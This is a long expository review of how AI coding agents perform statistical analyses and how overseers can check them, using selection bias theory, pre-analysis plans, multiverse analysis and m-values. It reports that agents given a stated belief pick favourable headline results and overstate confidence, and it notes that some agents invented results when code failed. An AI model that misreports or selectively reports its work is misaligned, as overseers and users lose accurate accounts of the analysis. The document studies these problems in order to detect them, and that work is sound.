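Liu's agents are much newer, but their verdicts were still too confident. When they predicted that their forecasts would beat the historical average, the average probability they assigned was 59% to 69%, depending on the model. The forecasts beat it 35% to 48% of the time.

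### Whether a stated belief changes the estimates

Alizadeh and colleagues also ran their agents with a prompt stating the belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and, for that reason, favouring tougher immigration laws. The average estimate barely changed, going from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could be chance. The nearly unchanged estimates seem to contradict the findings of Miao and colleagues, whose agents' stated beliefs clearly changed the estimates they reported from the same survey.

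The findings differ partly because the researchers compared different estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, which cannot show bias in which result an agent picks. Miao and colleagues mainly compared the one estimate that each agent chose to report. But this does not fully explain the conflict, because the averages over all of Miao and colleagues' specifications also diverged.

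Feedback probably matters more. Miao's agents could react to each round of results, whereas Alizadeh's had to commit to their plans before running anything. Miao's first round, before the agents had seen any results, is therefore the closest match to Alizadeh's design, and the two experiments agree there.

The agents that gave the 18 supportive verdicts had already committed to a plan, so the verdict was the main choice left once they knew the results. An agent free to keep exploring might also have changed its estimates, so the stability of Claude Code's estimates could be due as much to the protocol as to the model.

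Other differences in the instructions would make Miao's gap larger. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. Miao's personas also told each agent to "trust your own judgment about which findings are most credible and important", which almost invites the agent to be selective.

Alizadeh's agents, by contrast, read that an earlier study had found no general effect and that their job was to test whether this held up. Published results can strongly influence agents. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, adding the published paper to the materials reduced Claude Code's success rate at recognising impossible tasks from 100% to 63%, and Codex's from 100% to 90%.

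Alizadeh's models were also newer than Miao's and may be harder to sway. But Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they replaced Claude with GPT-5.4, so the effect is not limited to Anthropic's models.

A single sentence about earlier research also changed the conclusions of Liu's even newer agents. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted that it would beat the historical average in 32% of datasets when told that this was very unlikely to work, and in 61% when told that earlier studies had found a real signal. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the figures were 34% and 87%. Some of this shift may be reasonable, because a good analyst should need less evidence for something that earlier studies support. And Liu measured verdicts, which may be easier to change than estimates.

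The most plausible explanation is that a belief affects the analysis mainly through how the agent reacts to results, and that Alizadeh's design gave the agent little opportunity to react. This is still a guess, because the two experiments differ in many ways.

An experiment that varied these features separately could settle it. Researchers would give the models from both studies the same three sets of instructions, one stating a belief, one stating the opposite belief, and one stating no belief. In half the runs, the model would fix all its specifications before seeing any results, and in the other half it would choose them over ten rounds with the results visible. In every run, the model would submit all its estimates, one headline estimate and a verdict.

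If feedback matters, the average estimates should diverge only in runs where the model gets results along the way. If selection matters, the headline estimates should diverge in both halves. If the newer models are more resistant, their gaps should be small everywhere. With four models and 20 runs for each combination, the experiment would take 480 runs. At Miao's cost of about $1.68 per run, the total would be roughly $800, though stronger models would cost more.

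A test that needs even fewer resources could reuse the estimates from Alizadeh's default runs. Researchers could give the lists of estimates to new agents with opposing beliefs and ask each agent to choose one headline result. Because the agents could not run new analyses, any gap between the two groups would have to come from selection.

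## What theory says about selective reporting when analysis is cheap

An agent that picks one headline result from a long list of analyses can find support for a hypothesis even when there is no effect. When there is no effect, a test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of giving a non-significant result. If *k* such tests are independent, the chance that none is significant is 0.95^*k*, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^*k*. For 20 tests, that is 64%.

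A stricter threshold, the obvious remedy, works only if the number of tests stays small. At the 0.5% level, 20 tests produce at least one false positive about 10% of the time, but 1,000 tests do so 99% of the time. At the price Miao and colleagues paid, an agent can run 1,000 tests for about $17.

Real rates are lower because specifications run on the same data are correlated. If every pair of test statistics has a correlation of 0.5, the 64% falls to about 42% and the 99% to about 49%. Specifications that differ only in one minor control can be correlated much more strongly, and then running a thousand of them raises the false-positive rate only slightly above that of running one. An agent looking for a particular answer gains most from choices that change the estimate a lot, such as whether to use the stock or the flow of immigrants.

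As Gelman and Loken argued, selection can inflate false positives even when the analyst never runs a second test. Gunsilius and colleagues describe an agent that runs one analysis, sees its p-value, and reports it with probability 1 − *p*, so it nearly always reports a p-value of 0.01 and rarely one of 0.9. When there is no effect, 9.75% of the p-values it reports are below 0.05. An analyst who ran two independent tests and reported the smaller p-value would have the same rate (1 − 0.95²).

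### When each step depends on the last

The formula 1 − 0.95^*k* assumes that the analyst fixed the list of tests in advance. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies adaptive data analysis, in which the analyst chooses each step after seeing earlier results.

Suppose a thousand people each toss a coin, and an analyst tries to predict the results from 1,000 yes-or-no traits that have nothing to do with the tosses. By chance, each trait matches slightly more or slightly less than half the tosses. The analyst reverses the traits that match less than half, which brings the average match to 51.3%, and then predicts each toss by a majority vote of all the traits. The vote gets about 79% of these tosses right, but it would get only half right for new people.

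Correcting for the 1,001 tests the analyst ran would not help, because 79% is about 18 standard errors above 50%. The analyst used the data to choose among 2^1000 possible votes.

The usual protection is a holdout, a random part of the data that the analyst sets aside for checking. It works well once, but if the analyst can check every trait on it and see the exact score, the same trick will make the vote look accurate there too.

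Thresholdout, the reusable holdout algorithm from Dwork and colleagues, limits what the analyst learns about the holdout. The analyst submits a quantity, such as the share of tosses that a rule predicts correctly, and the algorithm calculates it on the training data and the holdout. If the two values are close, the analyst learns only that. If they are further apart, the algorithm returns a noisy version of the holdout result, as *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, nearly all the individual traits in the example would pass without revealing their holdout scores. The vote would fail because it scores 79% on the training data and about 50% on the holdout.

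Dwork and colleagues also explain why short answers are safe. After *k* yes-or-no answers, the analyst has at most 2^*k* possible next steps. If each has at most a probability β of giving a misleading result, the chance that the chosen one misleads is at most 2^*k* × β. With ten answers and a β of one in 100,000, this bound is about 1%.

The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the analyst does not overfit too often. The guarantee assumes independent observations from one population, and repeated surveys of the same countries violate that assumption. It also holds only if someone prevents the agent from accessing the holdout directly.

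A bigger limitation is that a holdout only protects against chance patterns. If someone split the immigration survey's respondents at random, the pooled slope would be similar in both halves, and so would the within-country slope. An analyst could choose whichever slope they preferred, and it would pass the check.

### What a plan commits the analyst to

In *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (2024), Kasy and Spiess model an analyst who reports to a decision-maker with different interests, such as a drug company reporting to a regulator. The company sees the data and chooses which statistics to report, and the regulator cannot tell whether it left any out.

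Suppose the company reports good results for two groups of patients and says it has no usable data on three others. A company that really lacked the data and one that hid three bad results would submit the same report. If the regulator approves drugs based on reports like this, companies benefit from hiding bad results, but if it rejects them, some good drugs never reach patients.

A plan helps because the company has to commit to it before seeing the data. The company can use what it knows, such as which groups will have enough patients, to propose a test. The regulator then applies that test and assumes the worst about any planned result that is missing, so the company gains nothing by hiding one.

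In this model, a plan commits the analyst in advance to a particular analysis and to how the results will determine the decision, including what happens if some results are missing. The model also requires that the analyst has not seen the data before writing the plan. With a public dataset, an agent could run a thousand specifications before writing it.

### Why a higher bar invites more search

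Many papers have no binding plan, so readers rely on robustness checks, which are alternative analyses that authors report to show that a result holds up. Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres model the value of these checks when testing takes few resources in *Editorial Screening When Science Is Cheap* (2026). Sekeres presents a simpler version of the model in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*.

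The simpler version starts with a fixed hypothesis and a finite list of reasonable tests. The tests are independent, and each is more likely to be favourable if the hypothesis is true. The author wants to publish, runs as many tests as their resources allow, and submits only the favourable ones. The editor knows this but cannot see how many tests the author ran.

Suppose each test comes out favourable half the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. The editor thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false, and asks for five favourable tests.

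| Tests the author runs | Chance that a false claim gets five | Chance that a true claim gets five | Chance that a claim with five is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Under 0.0001% | 3% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 10% | Over 99.9% | 91% |
| 100 | 56% | Over 99.9% | 64% |
| 200 | 97% | Over 99.9% | 51% |

The editor sees five favourable results in every row. By the last row they are almost worthless, because nearly every claim can produce them.

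Requiring ten favourable results only delays the problem, because an author who can run 400 tests will find ten for over 99% of false claims. The number required has to grow with the number of tests the author can run. If authors can run 100 tests and the editor requires 25 favourable results, nearly all true claims pass, but fewer than one in a billion false claims do.

The full model allows for correlated tests and lets the author decide when to stop searching, given the cost of each test. The journal commits to its rule in advance. According to the summary of results in dyb's blog post *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, a stricter significance threshold makes authors search harder without helping the journal tell good papers from bad ones. More disclosure helps only if it grows in proportion to authors' capacity to test. A short list of results is uninformative even from an honest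 and thorough author, because someone who searched for favourable results could submit the same list.

Fishman and Sekeres compared an agent's 14-minute reproduction with the 40 hours that the fastest human reanalysis took in a large replication project, and estimated a roughly 172-fold reduction in the time an analysis takes. The median paper in their sample reported 50 regressions, and they calculate that keeping false findings at 5% of accepted papers would now require a paper to report about 7,000. They use that number to illustrate why journals should stop counting checks, and it depends heavily on the single timing comparison.

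The result also depends on how the model treats correlation between specifications. Each specification has a correlation of about 0.15 with the one before and almost none with earlier ones, so 1,000 specifications are equivalent to about 850 independent ones. But all specifications on one dataset share much of the same sampling error, however many the author runs. A long search is therefore probably less dangerous, and extra checks less useful, than the model implies.

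Sekeres proposes that editors pick tests at random from the fixed list. In the example above, a favourable result on one randomly chosen test raises the chance that the claim is true from 50% to 91%. That is about as much as the editor learns from five favourable tests that the author selected from 50.

Random audits do not stop authors from trying many hypotheses and reporting only those that pass. If the editor checked all 20 tests on the list and required at least five to be favourable, only 0.3% of false claims would pass. But an author who tried 1,000 false hypotheses would still have a 92% chance of finding one that did, and NHANES alone has more than 240,000 pairs of variables to test.

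The model also assumes that false claims fail most tests, but a false causal claim can pass most of them. If a missing variable biases every specification in the same direction, as may have happened with the red-card data, auditing all the specifications will not reveal the bias.

Authors may also have good reason not to disclose how many analyses they tried. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) warns that those who report the number honestly may do worse in peer review than those who do not. To remove this incentive, editors would have to stop counting disclosure against authors.

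### The missing test

A software agent may also try fifty versions of a program and deliver only the one that works, and its user will be happy. Fa and Culjak argue that this is safe because tests can reject a bad program, so each attempt narrows the options. An agent that tries fifty regressions usually has no test that can reject a bad one, and a new regression does not prove an earlier one wrong. Without new measurements, more analysis tends to add plausible explanations instead of eliminating them.

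The contrast is a matter of degree. Some data analysis can be tested, as when Liu checked whether agents' forecasts beat the historical average. A program can pass all its tests and still not do what the user needs. But for a claim like "immigration reduces support for welfare," an agent working alone with the survey has no comparable way to check its answer.

Fa and Culjak propose that researchers treat an agent-assisted claim from observational data as incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to refute it. The agent would look for ways that confounding, measurement error or arbitrary choices could have produced the result. Journals would require code that runs, and reviewers could use their own agents to try to refute the main claim. Agents reduce the work these attempts take, just as they reduce the work of the original analysis.

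Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a system that runs a sequence of refutation tests and converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. The system can multiply e-values from successive tests. If there is no effect, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the agent can decide when to stop testing without inflating the false-positive rate. This guarantee requires each e-value to be valid given the earlier results, which is hard to ensure when all the tests use the same data.

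Refutation can also be selective. If a test detects a real effect half the time, an agent that runs five independent versions has a 97% chance of getting at least one that misses the effect, which it can then report. In the vitamin D experiment, Fa and Culjak's second agent found no link with depression after they had asked it to find none. So the agent also needs a rule, set beforehand, for what counts as a refutation.

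*On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of refutation tests in simulated searches for trading strategies, where the right answers were known. In one condition with fairly weak signals, 24% of the discoveries from an ordinary search were false. Refutation tests eliminated the false discoveries, but a strategy was adopted in only about 19 of 400 repetitions (4.7%). With so few adoptions, the true error rate could still be above 10%. When signals were strong, the ordinary search was wrong at most 1% of the time and the tests added nothing.

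*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski et al.) proposes testing the agent itself by making reasonable changes to its inputs and checking whether it can still distinguish signal from noise.

### What changes when the record is complete

The models of plans and editorial screening assume that nobody can see the results an analyst left out. This need not be true of an AI analyst. The editor could use a complete log of the AI's work to see which row of the table applies, and the regulator would no longer have to assume the worst about missing results.

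A log is less useful when the agent chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. In the coin-toss example, the log would list 1,001 tests and a final result that remains significant after correction for all of them. But an overseer can rerun an AI analyst on different data. If the overseer shuffled the tosses among the people and repeated the whole procedure, the new vote would again get about 79% right, which would show that the original result meant nothing. *Phantom Evidence* supports measuring what chance produces instead of assuming it.

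Gunsilius and colleagues also use their replays on random subsamples to correct the p-value. A subsample counts as favourable if the chosen analysis gives a p-value on it at least as small as the reported one. They multiply the reported p-value by the rate at which the agent picks that analysis on favourable subsamples, then divide by the rate at which it picks that analysis across all subsamples.

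For example, suppose an agent reports *p* = 0.03 and picks the same analysis on 60% of favourable subsamples and 30% of the others. When there is no effect, 3% of datasets would be favourable, so the agent would pick that analysis 0.03 × 60% + 0.97 × 30% = 30.9% of the time. The corrected p-value is 0.03 × 60/30.9, or about 0.058, which is no longer significant.

The correction assumes that the agent selects analyses in much the same way on smaller samples. It also requires the agent to describe its analysis accurately, which Gunsilius and colleagues call the "trust your agent" assumption. That is a strong assumption, since some agents have invented results when their code failed. Replays can also be slow. In some of the experiments, choosing an analysis took the agent up to 157,000 times as long as running the code.

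A log can also be complete for one run but omit others. A user could run an agent 20 times on a private computer and submit only the log of the best run, in which every entry would be genuine. If each run had a 5% chance of a false positive, the best of the 20 could be a false positive up to 64% of the time. To prevent this, the overseer has to control where the agent runs, or at least have a reliable record of every run.

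## Multiverse analysis as a check

With multiverse analysis, an overseer can check a result without relying on the analyst to hand over a complete log of what they did. The overseer takes the same data, works out which analyses someone could reasonably have run, runs all of them or a large sample, and sees where the reported result falls among the others.

### Listing and running the alternatives

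Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, demonstrated the method on a published study of 275 women. The study's authors had reported that single women were less religious at the fertile point of their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012). Between the questionnaires and that p-value lay at least five choices that the data did not settle:

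- which days of the cycle count as high or low fertility (5 options)
- how to predict the start of the next period (2 options)
- whether a woman who is "dating or involved with only one partner" counts as single, as in a relationship, or as neither (3 options)
- whether to drop women with irregular cycles, judged by either calculated or self-reported cycle length (3 options)
- whether to drop women who were unsure of their dates (2 options)

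Steegen and colleagues took options from the original authors' other papers where they could, which makes it hard for those authors to call them unreasonable. The options give 180 combinations. Steegen and colleagues removed 60 that were inconsistent, such as those that use a woman's reported cycle length to decide whether to drop her but her calculated cycle length to predict her next period. They ran the original test on the remaining 120 versions of the data, and seven gave a significant result, including the published one. If fertility had no effect, about six of the 120 would be significant on average.

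A second study, with 502 women, had a third way to predict the next period, which gave 210 consistent combinations. Its results were split, with the effect on social attitudes, for instance, significant in 49% of the combinations. Steegen and colleagues laid out all the p-values in a grid and found that most of the split came from how they classified the "dating" women. The effect was almost always significant when they counted these women as single, and almost never when they counted them as in a relationship. A clearer question about relationships would have removed that choice and cut the 210 combinations to 70. A multiverse analysis is probably most useful for finding the measurement or piece of theory that needs work.

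### Testing the whole set at once

The 120 analyses use data from the same women, so we can't treat them as separate tests when judging whether the seven significant results, which look like chance, really are. To address this, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, propose sorting the estimates from smallest to largest, plotting them as a curve with the choices behind each estimate marked underneath, and then testing the curve as a whole.

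One example from Simonsohn and colleagues is the claim that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. Critics had published four letters, each objecting to a particular part of the analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues instead ran 1,728 specifications that they considered reasonable. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more, and 37 were statistically significant. To find out what chance alone would produce, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times, which breaks any link between names and deaths, and reran all 1,728 specifications each time. In 425 of the shuffled datasets, at least 37 results were significant, so the p-value for the full set of specifications is 425/500 = 0.85.

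They did the same with an experiment in which researchers had sent employers made-up CVs, some under distinctively Black names. The table gives the results for three ways of summarising each curve.

| Published claim | Estimates with the predicted sign | Also significant | p, by median estimate | p, by share with that sign | p, by share also significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 1,704 of 1,728 | 37 | 0.459 | 0.156 | 0.850 |
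| Black names get fewer callbacks | 90 of 90 | 85 | under 0.002 | 0.125 | under 0.002 |
| Black names gain less from a better CV | 79 of 90 | 13 | 0.030 | 0.130 | 0.162 |

Nearly 99% of the hurricane estimates have the predicted sign, but the p-value for that share is 0.156. Specifications that use the same data tend to produce estimates with the same sign, even when that sign is due to chance. Even the callback result, which is strong, has a p-value of only 0.125 on this measure, because all 90 estimates also had the same sign in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets. Readers therefore learn very little from "90% of specifications agree" unless they also know how often that much agreement occurs by chance.

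In the bottom row, the problem is instead that analysts can report whichever statistic suits their view of the claim. The median gives p = 0.030, and the share of significant results gives p = 0.162. The joint test therefore needs a decision rule too, or it becomes another analytic choice.

Whether shuffling is appropriate also depends on how the data arose. It suits the CVs, because the researchers assigned the names at random, and it suits the hurricanes if any storm could have received any name. Immigrants do not settle in countries at random, so although a joint test on the immigration survey could show that the association is too strong to be due to chance, it could not show that immigration produced it rather than some other difference between countries.

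### Agents in place of a hand-made list

Simonsohn and colleagues admit that nobody can think of every reasonable analysis in one sitting. Listing analyses by hand takes a lot of work, and the list reflects one person's idea of what is possible. AI agents remove most of that work. Jessica Hullman writes in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* that turning a paper into a multiverse is now trivial, since one can ask Claude Code to reproduce the analysis and then add variations.

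Miao and colleagues went further and built the list from their agents' own work, pooling every specification the immigration agents had tried, not just the ones they reported. The opposing personas, a source of bias in the experiment described earlier, help here because they lead agents to analyses that a neutral agent might never try. The pool also included specifications from a neutral persona, for a total of about 6,000, of which 4,392 passed quality checks and an AI review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. The median estimate was −0.0017, or about a sixth of a percentage point less support for welfare for each extra percentage point of immigrants.

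Bertran and colleagues built their curves from the final analysis of each run. An AI auditor passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs. On the television-news question, estimates from the runs that passed still ranged from negative to positive, although every agent had the same estimand. Bertran and colleagues want any AI-generated analysis to come with a multiverse of this kind and the full prompts.

The prompts given to agents affect which analyses end up in the multiverse. Miao's agents were told to vary seven kinds of choice, to try subgroups and single survey years, and not to settle on one method early. Agents with a plainer request would probably have produced a narrower range. When a language model also generates the data, the prompt is itself one of the choices to vary. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh used language models as stand-ins for survey respondents and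 varied the prompt, the model and the settings. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans persisted on all three survey questions, but on gun control, the wording of the question accounted for 2.5 times as much variation as any other choice.

A multiverse this large also lets researchers check which choices lead to which answer. Miao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the sign of an estimate from a description of the specification. Given one specification with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, it correctly identified which was which 92% of the time. The best predictors were the area of welfare policy, the countries included, the measure of immigration (stock or flow), the controls and the statistical method.

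This contrasts sharply with the human immigration experiment, whose organisers could explain very little of the variation from the choices they had recorded. The comparison is not exact, because predicting a sign is easier than predicting a size. The 92% is probably also too high. Miao and colleagues tested the classifier on specifications picked at random, and since agents often change one detail at a time, the training data probably contained near copies of the test cases. But the classifier can use combinations of choices, which simpler models mostly miss, so its success supports the suspicion that much of the "hidden universe" of variation came from the recorded choices. It also means that someone who wants a negative estimate can have a good idea of which choices will produce one before running any analysis.

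### The m-value

Miao and colleagues also propose a number that says how unusual a reported result is within the multiverse. Let *T* be the result of an analysis drawn at random from the defensible analyses of a dataset, and let *t* be the result that someone reported. The m-value is

m = 2 × min{P(*T* ≤ *t*), P(*T* ≥ *t*)}.

m is twice the share of defensible analyses whose estimates are at least as extreme as the reported one in the same direction. Suppose an overseer has 200 defensible analyses and a report claims a strong negative effect. If 6 of the 200 give an estimate at least as negative, the share is 6/200 = 0.03 and m = 0.06. The doubling follows the usual convention for p-values and accounts for the fact that the report could have been just as extreme in the other direction.

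An m-value is how often other defensible analyses of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. It differs from a p-value, which is how often the same analysis would give such a result on other data if there were no effect. The m-value requires no assumption about whether the effect exists. If people reported analyses picked at random from the multiverse, 5% of reports would have an m-value below 0.05, 10% below 0.10, and so on. An excess of small m-values therefore suggests that the reported analyses were not picked at random.

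The m-value comes from a sample of analyses, so it has a margin of error. With 200 independent analyses, the standard error of the share 0.03 is √(0.03 × 0.97/200), or about 0.012, so the m-value of 0.06 could easily be 0.02 or 0.10. Specifications from the same agent run are not independent, which makes the true margin wider. Miao and colleagues account for this by resampling whole runs.

They call the procedure for estimating m-values the Agentic Bootstrap, after the bootstrap, a standard method that measures uncertainty by resampling the data. Here agents resample the analyses instead. The 60 agent runs that produced the immigration multiverse cost about $100, and the same multiverse can be used to check every report on the question.

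The middle 95% of the estimates in that multiverse spanned 0.040, while the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis spanned 0.014. By this measure, the choice of analysis added about 2.8 times as much uncertainty as one confidence interval shows. But part of the spread between analyses is ordinary sampling noise, because specifications for different countries or years use different respondents, and the instruction to vary everything also widened it. Still, a reader who saw only one confidence interval would badly underestimate how much the estimate could change.

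The m-value detects heavy selection more reliably than light selection. Suppose an analyst draws 20 independent analyses from the multiverse and reports the most favourable one. Its m-value falls below 0.05 only if the result is in the most favourable 2.5% of the multiverse, which has a 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%, chance of happening. With 100 draws, the chance of detection rises to 92%.

A high m-value can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose half of the defensible analyses find a strong positive effect and the other half a strong negative one. A typical positive result has half of the positive analyses beyond it, which is a quarter of the total, so m = 0.5. The result is ordinary, but the data still don't settle the sign. The immigration multiverse is a milder case. Its middle 95% runs from −5.3 to +2.9 on the Z scale, so reports with Z-values of −4 and +2.5 would both pass a check at m =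 0.05, although their effects are statistically significant and have opposite signs. An overseer needs to look at the whole distribution as well as the m-value.

### Why human results landed in the tails

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 results from the 42 human teams with a known stance on immigration. If the teams had picked analyses at random from the agents' multiverse, 5% of their results would have been in its most extreme 5%, but 13.5% were. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues say this is consistent with substantial selective reporting.

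Selection is one possible explanation, but a result can also be far out because the people who produced it analysed the data in a way the agents never tried. Miao and colleagues found that about 80% of the human results came from a type of statistical model the agents had also used. They call this a large overlap, but it leaves about 180 human results from types of model the agents never used, which is more than all the results in the tails. The match also doesn't account for the sample, measures or controls, so the real overlap is smaller than 80%. Repeating the calculation with only the matched results would be an easy first test.

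Mistakes are another explanation. AI reviewers corrected and screened the agents' specifications, but Miao and colleagues mention no such screening for the human results, some of which came from code with known errors. Their example of a tail result is an estimate of −0.35, with a Z of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03. Taken literally, it means that support for welfare falls by 35 percentage points for each one-point rise in the share of immigrants, so a three-point rise would eliminate it. That looks more like an error than a choice made to get a striking result.

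The human teams also had unusually little reason to select which results to report. They were guaranteed co-authorship whatever they found, and these 42 teams reported about 21 results each instead of one headline result. Results from the same team are similar, so the excess in the tails could come from a handful of teams with unusual models. Six teams' results would be enough to fill the tails. The tests behind Miao and colleagues' very small p-values treat the 897 results as independent, which overstates the evidence.

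To check whether the m-values depended on the agent, Miao and colleagues rebuilt the multiverse with OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4 in place of Claude. The two sets of m-values had a rank correlation of 0.93. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because an m-value mostly reflects how far a result is from the middle of the multiverse. Two multiverses with the same middle will rank the human results in nearly the same order, even if one is twice as wide as the other, but the width determines which results count as extreme. The two systems also agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the results. However, only 13.5% were below 0.05 in the original multiverse, so a system that put none below 0.05 would have agreed on 86.5%. Neither number shows whether both systems overlooked the same type of analysis.

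### What belongs in the multiverse

All these methods depend on someone deciding which analyses are defensible. Miao and colleagues gave this job to an AI reviewer and compared its decisions with those of statisticians, three for each of 40 analyses. The statisticians often disagreed with one another. At least two of the three accepted 31 of the analyses, and the AI reviewer agreed with the majority on 28 of the 40. A reviewer who accepted everything would have agreed on 31. The AI review may still catch gross errors, but this result is weak evidence that the 4,392 specifications are the ones experts would defend.

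Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, show that a loose standard can mislead badly. They simulated 300 people in whom inflammation raises depression, with a true effect of 0.20. An analyst can measure inflammation with four blood markers, one of which is nearly useless, and can control for age, pain, fatigue and a genetic trait. Combining 19 ways to use the markers, 16 sets of controls and 4 rules for extreme values gives 1,216 specifications. Their median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% were significant, some positive and some negative. An analyst who relied on the median would conclude that inflammation has no effect on depression.

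Most of the damage came from controlling for fatigue, which in the simulation is a result of both inflammation and depression. If two people are equally tired and one has little inflammation, that person is more likely to be tired because of depression. Comparing people with the same level of fatigue therefore creates a false negative link, which cancels the true positive one. Del Giudice and Gangestad then kept only the specifications that they could justify on causal and measurement grounds. There were six, with estimates from 0.14 to 0.16. (These fall short of 0.20 because the blood markers measure inflammation imperfectly.)

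The number of bad specifications grows quickly, since every choice multiplies the total. If an analysis involves five choices, each with two options and only one right, then one of the 32 combinations is right. With three options each, it is one of 243. Adding bad specifications can also make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose, in a different population, that poor sleep raised both inflammation and depression, and that inflammation had no effect on depression. The more specifications an analyst added that left out sleep, the higher the median estimate of inflammation's effect would be.

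The m-value is just as easy to shift. In the earlier example, 6 of 200 analyses were at least as extreme as the report, which gave an m-value of 0.06. If someone adds 200 weak analyses that all give estimates near zero, m falls to 0.03 and the report looks suspicious. If half of the added analyses are instead more extreme than the report, m rises to 0.53 and the report looks typical. Adding near copies of an analysis effectively gives it extra weight, which is why Simonsohn and colleagues leave out redundant specifications. Miao's multiverse weights each analysis by how many times the agents happened to try it.

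Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend mixing options in one multiverse only when there is good reason to think they are equivalent. If one option is clearly better, the analyst should use it alone. If nobody knows which is better, the analyst should build a separate multiverse for each. In their simulation, a researcher who wrongly thought that fatigue was a step between inflammation and depression would control for it and get six estimates close to zero. The researcher cannot tell from the data which view of fatigue is right, because both predict the same correlations. But two small multiverses at least show that the conclusion depends on how fatigue is treated, whereas a single combined multiverse makes the result look unstable without showing why.

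This is good advice, but it leaves a lot of room for judgement. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman point out in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that social scientists are often unsure what causes what, so the uncertain case may be the usual one. Without a plan made beforehand, researchers could also decide which options are equivalent after seeing which ones support their result. They would then be selectively reporting multiverses instead of single analyses.

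Researchers have already had a dispute of this sort over teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve and concluded that any link was small. Twenge and colleagues questioned some of their choices, ran their own curve on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative link between social media and well-being among girls. The second group asked a narrower question, which may explain much of the difference. Measurement may also matter, because Orben and Przybylski's multiverse included more than 15,000 shortened versions of well-being questionnaires. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that a single item from one 25-item questionnaire has a reliability (the share of its variation that is signal rather than noise) of about 0.14, compared with 0.80 for the whole. Under the standard formula, using that item instead of the whole questionnaire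 would by itself shrink a correlation to about 40% of its size.

Mixing estimands causes a similar problem. Rohrer and colleagues describe a multiverse of political science models that seemed to show wide disagreement. Auspurg, one of the two sociologists who had reanalysed the red-card data, found that much of the variation came from models that nobody could justify after choosing a clear estimand. Miao's immigration multiverse can be criticised for the same reason, because it combines six areas of welfare policy with both stocks and flows of immigrants. A report about pensions could get a low m-value because most of the other analyses were about something else.

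### What a reader should conclude

Hullman worries mainly about what happens after the analyses have run. As a test, she gave Claude Code one of her own papers, a study of how people label images when they can see how uncertain an AI's prediction is, and asked for a multiverse. The work went much faster than it would have by hand, but Claude Code summarized the multiverse by counting how many specifications gave a significant result. Hullman objects that specifications are "not draws from a probability distribution". Only one process produced the data, and running a wrong model many times doesn't make it more likely to be right.

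Her objection applies to the immigration multiverse, where 71% of the estimates were negative. That figure does not mean there is a 71% chance that immigration lowers support for welfare. In the hurricane curve, a much larger share of the estimates had the same sign, and the result was still compatible with chance.

The objection applies only partly to the m-value. When agents generate the analyses, there is a probability distribution, because each run involves chance and anyone can repeat it. But that distribution describes only what those agents do with that prompt. A low m-value is therefore a reason to ask how someone arrived at a result, not evidence that the result is false. In the depression simulation, the well-justified estimate of 0.15 is well above the median of the large multiverse and far closer to the truth than the median is.

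One alternative is to ignore the frequencies and treat every result from a defensible analysis as possible. If all the defensible analyses agree, the reader can be fairly confident that the choices among them don't matter. If even one disagrees, the question stays open until someone finds a reason to reject that analysis. Rohrer and colleagues think few readers will accept this, because it allows a single analysis to block a conclusion. It also makes the choice of which analyses to include even more important. But it rightly directs attention to whether the analyses that disagree are any good.

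Rohrer and colleagues are more comfortable using multiverses to criticise a result than to find the answer. The colleagues include Gelman, who helped to write the original multiverse paper. A critic can show that a reported result is fragile by finding several analyses that the author could just as well have run and that give a different answer, even if the list of analyses isn't perfect. An overseer who receives a single, confidently stated conclusion from an AI analyst is in the critic's position, and can run this check for less than an hour of a statistician's time would cost.

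To go beyond criticism, an overseer would need something like the joint test, which is fairly easy to run with the agents' saved code. The overseer could shuffle the immigration figures many times, rerun the same specifications each time, and see how often at least 71% of the estimates lean one way. But the agents chose nine tenths of their specifications after seeing earlier results from the real data, so the list may already favour certain answers. The first-round specifications would make a fairer test because the agents wrote them before they had any results.

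## Fixing the analysis in advance

An overseer can also have the analyst commit to an analysis before seeing any results. If the analyst sticks to it, readers can take the p-value at face value, because the data could not have affected the choice of test.

### What each commitment fixes

Commitments differ in how much they settle. The table uses the question of whether immigration reduces support for welfare.

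| Commitment | What it settles | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | The quantity, such as the change in support within a country for each extra point of immigrants | Countries, controls and statistical model |
| Specification | Those choices too | How to turn the estimate into a verdict |
| Decision rule | Which results count as support | The specification, unless the analyst fixes that separately |
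| Preregistration | Whatever the registered document spells out | Whatever it omits or leaves vague |
| Registered Report | The plan, and the journal's decision to publish | Departures that reviewers miss |
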